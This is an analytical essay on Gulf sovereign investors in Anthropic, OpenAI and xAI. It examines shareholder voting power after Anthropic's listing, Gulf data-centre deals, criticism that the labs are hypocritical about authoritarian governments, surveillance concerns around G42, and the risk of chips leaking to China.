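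The founders' joint company holds the Class F share, which gives them 50.1% of the general votes. Issuing more stock doesn't dilute that percentage. The Long-Term Benefit Trust uses the Class T share to elect four of the seven directors. Existing trustees choose new ones, so outside shareholders have no say in who sits on the trust either.

A Gulf fund that held 2% of all Class A shares would have just under 1% of the general votes, because Class A as a whole has 49.9%. The fund could vote on three directors, but the founders can fill all three seats without anyone's help. It would have no vote on the other four directors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the company's warning that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of shareholder votes.

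The 2% figure is realistic. Amazon, Google and Anthropic's charitable fund hold about a third of the company in Class N shares, so 2% of Class A is about 1.3% of the whole company. That was worth roughly $22 billion at the first day's closing price. MGX's stake must be at least about that large.

The fund would have more weight in two situations. If most of the founders can't agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes generally follow the split among Class A holders. In the example, this would in effect give the fund 2% of the vote instead of 1%. The Class F share also disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders remaining in their joint company. Class A holders would then elect the three directors, but the trust would still choose the majority.

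Control over the board also gives only indirect control over Claude. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that even the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They choose directors, who supervise the executives who make the decisions. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. A Gulf fund has no formal role in that either, and would have to persuade people who owe it nothing under the company's charter.

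Investors had slightly more formal power before the listing. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, describes the board as it stood in early October. Holders of voting preferred stock, the kind that investors usually receive in private funding rounds, elected one of the seven directors. If QIA's and MGX's shares carried votes, the two funds had a small part in filling that seat. Even so, their role was close to the "purely financial investment" that Amodei said he wanted.

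### OpenAI, xAI and data centres in the Gulf

Abu Dhabi is both an investor in OpenAI and a partner in its data centre plans. MGX first invested in the company in 2024 and co-led its $122 billion funding round in 2026. In May 2025, during President Trump's trip to the region, the American and UAE governments announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI and its partners then announced Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt data centre on that campus, with the first 200 megawatts planned for 2026. G42 is building it, and OpenAI and the American software company Oracle are to run it.

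Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both MGX, a large investor in OpenAI, and G42, which is building one of OpenAI's biggest data centres. If OpenAI had a dispute with Abu Dhabi, it could lose future funding and access to computers it was already relying on. Amodei's complaint in July 2025 about rivals' "5GW training runs" probably referred to this campus. None of this establishes that MGX demanded the data centre as a condition of its investment.

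xAI has taken money from more of the region than either of its rivals. When it announced a $6 billion round in December 2024, its list of investors included MGX, QIA, Oman's sovereign wealth fund and Kingdom Holding, a Saudi investment company partly owned by the Public Investment Fund. MGX later joined its $20 billion round. HUMAIN, the Saudi state's AI company, is a shareholder as well, and in November 2025 it announced a plan with xAI for a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia. Musk's company has thus done both of the things that Anthropic set out to avoid, selling shares to the Saudi state and planning a data centre on its territory.

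Amodei ruled out building data centres in the Gulf, and Anthropic appears to have kept to that so far. None of its reported deals with Gulf funds includes a data centre in the region, and the suppliers that bought shares alongside the listing are American or Taiwanese. But his statement leaves unclear whether Anthropic could use data centres that already exist there. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all supply Anthropic with computing, have cloud data centres in the region. Running Claude on one of them for a local bank would be a much smaller step than training a new model in Abu Dhabi, but it would still put a copy of the model in the Gulf, so a clear policy would cover both cases.

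Amodei's rule also concerns where a data centre is located, and has little to do with who owns it. MGX and its partners have bought Aligned Data Centers, an American operator, and committed another $5 billion to expand it. In France, MGX plans to develop up to 3 gigawatts of data centre capacity with the state investment bank Bpifrance and the AI company Mistral, which will get priority access. A lab could rent a data centre in Texas from an MGX company without breaking the rule, and the UAE would gain some of the bargaining power a landlord has over a large tenant.

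### What the documents leave out

At least three agreements that could matter here were private before the listing. loops identifies an Investors' Rights Agreement, a Voting Agreement and the agreement that governs the trust. The Investors' Rights Agreement is the most likely to contain a Gulf fund's rights to see financial information or to buy into later rounds. Investors sometimes also negotiate a side letter, a separate contract that gives one of them extra rights. When a company lists, it has to publish contracts that are material to its business, but a side letter promising one shareholder quarterly figures may not qualify. American rules also require the company to name holders of more than 5% of a class of voting shares, a threshold that a fund with 2% does not meet.

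Amazon and Google, which both supply Anthropic, own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, without general votes. Zinner explains that suppliers also have contractual rights, for instance over when Anthropic can draw on financing they have promised and what happens if it fails to pay rent. He adds that having these rights doesn't mean a supplier has used them to apply pressure. Amazon and Google are better placed than MGX to influence Anthropic, although neither answers to an authoritarian government.

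The Gulf funds could have applied pressure even without formal rights. Securities filings wouldn't record a remark over dinner or an executive's decision to avoid offending an investor. Evidence of such influence would have to come from emails, former employees or a change in what the company is willing to say in public.

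## What lab leaders said in public and how critics answered

A lab's public statements are one of the few places where outsiders might notice if Gulf investors had made it more cautious. Anthropic has published a great deal about AI and authoritarian governments but very little about its own Gulf shareholders. OpenAI has defended its partnership with Abu Dhabi at length, focusing mostly on data centres.

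### Anthropic on democracies and autocracies

In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei argued that democracies need to set the terms on which powerful AI is introduced. Otherwise, he wrote, authoritarian states might overpower them or use AI to abuse their own people. When the memo leaked, The Decoder presented this passage alongside it.

The essay also proposes that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain military superiority, then win over other countries by offering to share the technology's benefits "in exchange for supporting the coalition's strategy to promote democracy" (quoted in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*). Abu Dhabi and Qatar paid cash for their shares in Anthropic, and no account of the deals mentions a political condition. Selling shares isn't the same as sharing the technology, so the deals don't breach the plan, but the company did nothing to advance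 it either.

Anthropic publicly named QIA as a "significant" investor in September 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar's $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025), and it named MGX the following February.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, about a month before MGX co-led that round, Amodei ranked the groups he feared might use AI to seize or abuse power. He put the Chinese Communist Party first, then democracies with advanced AI, then non-democratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies, including his own. Countries that only host data centres worried him less than China because they don't develop frontier models, but he warned that their governments could seize the machines and run the models for their own ends. In a footnote, he said such data centres might help democracies compete with China, but he still advised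 caution about building very large ones where the rule of law is weak. He didn't discuss what happens when one of these governments owns part of a lab.

Anthropic returned to the subject on May 14, 2026, writing in *2028* that democracies "must lead" in AI and calling for tighter controls on China's access to chips. It focused on China as the regime most able to use AI to entrench authoritarian rule, but said it was concerned about any powerful authoritarian system with access to the most advanced models.

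Anthropic's paper lists "a colossal capital advantage from revenues and financing" among the strengths of American labs. Anthropic didn't mention that some of that financing had come from Abu Dhabi and Qatar. Two weeks later, the company announced another funding round that included MGX.

Anthropic seems to have missed an opportunity here, because the remark about capital suggests a respectable defence. Gulf money helps American labs outspend Chinese ones, and if China is the main danger, that may justify accepting a passive shareholder in Abu Dhabi. Anthropic would have had to explain why it treats one authoritarian government as a threat and another as a source of funds, but Amodei had already given half of that explanation in January.

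### OpenAI and "democratic AI"

Altman praised the UAE in public while trying to raise money there. In February 2024 he suggested that the country could serve as a regulatory sandbox, a place to test AI in a contained way and see what went wrong. He also said it was well placed to lead discussions about global rules. Fortune (2024) noted that he was seeking Middle Eastern investors for his chip venture at the time.

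OpenAI made its fuller case in May 2025, when it launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme to help governments build data centres and adapt ChatGPT to local needs. It offered them "democratic AI rails" as an alternative to authoritarian AI. Sherwood News' *OpenAI's plan for "democratic AI"* (2025) pointed out that the UAE and Saudi Arabia are both monarchies with a history of human rights violations. The UAE still became the first partner, and OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* described the programme as "rooted in democratic values" and said the UAE would be the first country to make ChatGPT available nationwide. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, repeated the phrase about democratic rails to Fox Business in *Trump enlists OpenAI to help launch first installment of Stargate Project*.

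"Democratic" can't describe the partner's government. Read most charitably, it means that the models come from a company in a democracy and answer questions more freely than Chinese ones do, which could be useful to a student in Dubai. But in the UAE, speech that damages "national unity" can bring life imprisonment or the death penalty, according to The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, so people may not dare to ask ChatGPT about politics. OpenAI also promises to adapt its AI to each country's culture. If the Emirati government decided what that meant for questions about political prisoners, little of the democratic advantage would remain.

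OpenAI also presents the partnership as a way to keep Chinese influence out of the region, and the Trump administration defended the Gulf deals on similar grounds, according to Axios' *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi* (2025). This argument is weaker than it sounds for data centres, because China doesn't have enough advanced chips for its own labs and could hardly have filled a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. Anthropic's May paper cites an estimate that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The argument is stronger for models, because Chinese labs let anyone download capable ones.

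Valentin Weber of the German Council on Foreign Relations thinks the deal forces the UAE to choose between American and Chinese technology. But he notes that the Chinese AI already in Emirati surveillance systems will stay there for years, according to MEA Tech Watch's *OpenAI's "Stargate UAE" Sparks Debate Over AI, Democracy, and Authoritarianism*.

### The charge of hypocrisy

Sam Biddle's June 2026 article in The Intercept, mainly an attack on Anthropic, contrasts the May paper's warnings about authoritarian AI with MGX's two investments that year. Biddle concludes that the company is as "calculating and ethically flexible" as its competitors. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told him that the UAE, like China, is at the forefront of AI surveillance, and that the stake makes Anthropic's arguments look more cynical than sincere. Anthropic declined to comment.

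Amodei had expected such accusations. According to Tangermann's *Leaked Slack Messages Show CEO of "Ethical AI" Startup Anthropic*, he called them a "comms headache" in the July 2025 memo and described the media as "always looking for hypocrisy, while also being very stupid", an insult that doesn't answer the critics.

Amodei gives a better answer elsewhere in the memo, which is that Anthropic never promised to avoid all business with authoritarian governments. It argued only that democracies should lead in AI, and a purely financial shareholder does not reduce that lead. Tangermann accuses Amodei of trying to "twist the narrative" by separating money from infrastructure, but the distinction is a good one, and it makes the case against Anthropic much weaker than the case against OpenAI.

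But Amodei's 2024 essay was also about protecting people who live under authoritarian rule, and on that Biddle has a point. Shares in Anthropic don't help Abu Dhabi overpower a democracy, but it's hard to see how a $20 billion gain for its government helps Emirati dissidents. Neither the January essay's discussion of autocracies nor the May paper addresses this.

Tokson suspects AI companies of cynically talking about national security to keep regulators away. That is harder to defend, because Amodei's January essay supports transparency laws for AI companies. According to *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei also says that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars by cutting off customers in China. The figure is the company's own, but a purely cynical company would have kept the customers. Still, Anthropic benefits from both chip controls on China, which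 hold back its competitors, and Gulf money, which pays for its computers, so its positions on them don't prove much about its principles.

Biddle's strongest complaint is that the paper leaves out the fact that authoritarian governments own part of Anthropic. The company had already named MGX in a funding announcement, so it wasn't keeping a secret. But anyone reading its policy paper about authoritarian AI would want to know about that ownership, and one paragraph would have been enough to disclose it.

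### Money for repressive governments

Amodei wrote that the investment would enrich "dictators" but described the harm only in general terms. Biddle is more specific, focusing on Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs both MGX and G42. A 2020 investigation by Bill Marczak of Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that studies digital surveillance, linked Tahnoon to hacking and spying operations. Marczak also tied Tahnoon and G42 to ToTok, a messaging app that the New York Times had exposed as an Emirati surveillance tool. A former G42 engineer later told WIRED that AI analysed all the app's calls and messages for anything the government found suspicious.

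Tahnoon could pay for all of this without a rise in Anthropic's share price. A surveillance agency with plenty of money is limited by its technology.

Selling services to Gulf firms looks more worrying than selling them shares. The Intercept found from internet records that G42 and MGX had configured their systems to give staff access to Anthropic's tools, including Claude. The records don't show how staff use the tools, and many employees at an investment company probably just want help with routine office work. But G42 is the company behind the alleged analysis of ToTok messages, and Amodei's case for selling Claude in the region depended on Anthropic enforcing its use policy.

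Biddle spends one paragraph on these records, although they raise a more serious question than the shareholding does. They raise the question of how closely Anthropic watches what G42 does with Claude, which Anthropic left unanswered when it refused to comment.

### Influence over what a lab will say

Biddle concedes that MGX probably has little influence, because it invested late and was likely to hold only a small part of the company. The stake has since become very valuable, but it still carries few votes.

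Amodei gave his best reply to this sort of worry in June 2026, when Bloomberg's Emily Chang asked who was really in charge at a company backed by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, among others. He answered that he had kept calling for export controls on chips for China, even though some chipmakers disagreed and Anthropic had signed more partnerships with them. This is good evidence, because the controls cost a company like Nvidia sales. But Chang didn't ask about Gulf funds, and Nvidia has more reason than they do to tolerate his views. It wants Anthropic as a customer, while MGX can put its next billion into OpenAI.

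A comparable test is whether Amodei criticises Gulf rulers. In the January essay he went surprisingly far in general terms, raising the possibility that once powerful AI exists, autocracy is "simply not a form of government that people can accept". Abu Dhabi's ruling family presumably disliked that, but MGX still co-led the next round. In the same discussion he named China and North Korea as repressive but no Gulf state, which could reflect tact towards investors or just his view that countries without frontier labs matter less.

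The May paper is more ambiguous. In it, Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep promoting American AI hardware and models abroad to deny Chinese companies a foothold. That is close to OpenAI's argument for building in Abu Dhabi, which Amodei had privately treated as part of a race to the bottom. Anthropic didn't say in the paper whether Abu Dhabi is a suitable place for the hardware. An investor that wanted more American chips in the Gulf would have welcomed the recommendation, but so would the White House, and Anthropic had at least as much reason to please the administration after its public fight with the Pentagon.

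Altman praised the UAE in 2024 while he was raising money there. This is a better example of what soft power might look like, because nobody had to demand the praise. But he may also have believed what he said, so this kind of evidence is inconclusive.

### Technology reaching China

Axios describes critics who fear that having American chips and expertise in the Gulf will make it easier for China to get both. The Gulf deals would supply the UAE with more than 500,000 Nvidia chips a year and Saudi Arabia with 18,000, according to de Boer's *Sam Altman Calls Critics of Trump's Middle East AI Chip Deals "Naïve"*. Critics came from both parties, and Altman called them "naïve".

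Examples in Anthropic's May paper suggest that there was good reason to worry about Chinese companies gaining access to American chips in the Gulf. American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The Financial Times reported that the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres. Export law doesn't prevent this, because it covers the sale of chips but not their use over the internet. Chinese companies could use chips in Abu Dhabi remotely in the same way.

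OpenAI replies that it developed the project in close coordination with the American government. The UAE had also cut Huawei out of its networks to secure a $1.5 billion Microsoft investment in G42, according to MEA Tech Watch, and that was a real concession. OpenAI and Oracle are due to run the Stargate site themselves, so they should be able to see who is using it. Security on the rest of the campus, another 4 gigawatts, will depend on other operators and on how closely Washington checks them.

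Financial interests may have influenced Washington's judgement. As part of its campaign to win over the administration, the UAE used $2 billion of cryptocurrency from Trump's own venture, World Liberty Financial, to invest in a crypto company, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* (2025). David Sacks, the administration's AI adviser, defended the agreement by saying that the UAE would fund data centres in America at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. This is a decent answer to fears that the industry will move abroad, but it doesn't address the risk that chips in Abu Dhabi will end up in Chinese hands.

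A purely financial stake gives the investor no chips or technical secrets, so very little of this applies to Anthropic. Commentators often confuse taking Gulf investment with training models in the Gulf. Kurko, for example, presents Amodei's phrase "race to the bottom" as a warning about foreign investment, but Amodei was mainly complaining about rivals that planned to train their models in the Gulf.

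### The example for other labs

OpenAI and xAI had both taken Gulf money before Amodei wrote his memo, so Anthropic did not start the practice. But Anthropic gave up the chance to be the lab that had refused. An OpenAI employee who objects to taking MGX's money can no longer point to a successful competitor that does without it.

Amodei takes this kind of influence seriously in other contexts. He told Chang that when trustworthy companies behave well, the rest look bad unless they follow, and that the point of being the leading company is to "pull the ecosystem along". If good behaviour spreads this way, bad behaviour presumably does too. That is in tension with the memo's account of Anthropic as stuck in a situation it couldn't change alone.

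He could reply that a lab has to be at the frontier to influence others, and that Anthropic set a better example by selling shares while refusing to build data centres in the region. No other lab seems to have followed that example so far. OpenAI went ahead with Stargate UAE, and xAI announced its Saudi data centre four months after the memo leaked.

### Supporting a ban while taking the money

Amodei's defence relies on the idea that a company can want a practice banned for everyone and still reluctantly engage in it while it is allowed. This position is consistent. Someone who favours higher taxes, for example, doesn't have to send the government extra money, because one person's donation would change almost nothing.

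A closer comparison is a politician who wants strict limits on campaign donations but accepts large ones until the law changes. Refusing them might mean losing to an opponent who doesn't want any limits. But donors can gain influence over the politician, and politicians who win under the old rules often lose interest in changing them, so voters can reasonably ask whether the politician is still trying to change the law.

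Amodei has campaigned for chip controls for years, at the risk of annoying Anthropic's suppliers. The May paper makes recommendations on chips, the copying of American models and exports, but none would limit how much of an American lab an authoritarian government can own. Anthropic could propose a cap on such governments' combined holdings in any frontier lab, or a requirement to publish their contracts. Without such a proposal, the defense that "we failed to prevent it" is mostly an excuse, at least for share sales.

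The reasoning also has to stop applying once a lab no longer needs the money. By the time of its listing in November 2026, Anthropic had plenty of cash, and investors had ordered close to seven times the shares on offer, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Gulf News, Varghese's newspaper. MGX still received shares. A company and its banks normally decide who gets shares in an offering, so Anthropic could probably have sold them to someone else. In Anthropic's defence, turning MGX away would have been largely symbolic, since MGX could have bought the same shares on the Nasdaq the next morning.

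Mowshowitz finds a similar attitude towards slowing down AI development in Anthropic's listing documents. In his reading, the company will accept outside evaluators even if other labs don't, but will take the other steps only if the whole industry does. That position may well be right, because a lab that slowed down alone might let a less careful one take the lead. The danger is that a company can make the same argument about any principle that costs money. Anthropic evidently doesn't always make it, since it gave up its Chinese customers and, according to Amodei, lost business by holding back its Mythos model over hacking risks.

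Amodei wrote in January that AI is such a "glittering prize" that even simple restraints are hard to impose with so much money at stake. In July 2025, Anthropic was about to approach authoritarian investors, so supporting a rule on such shareholders would have been expensive. Supporting one would cost the company far less now that it can raise money from the public.
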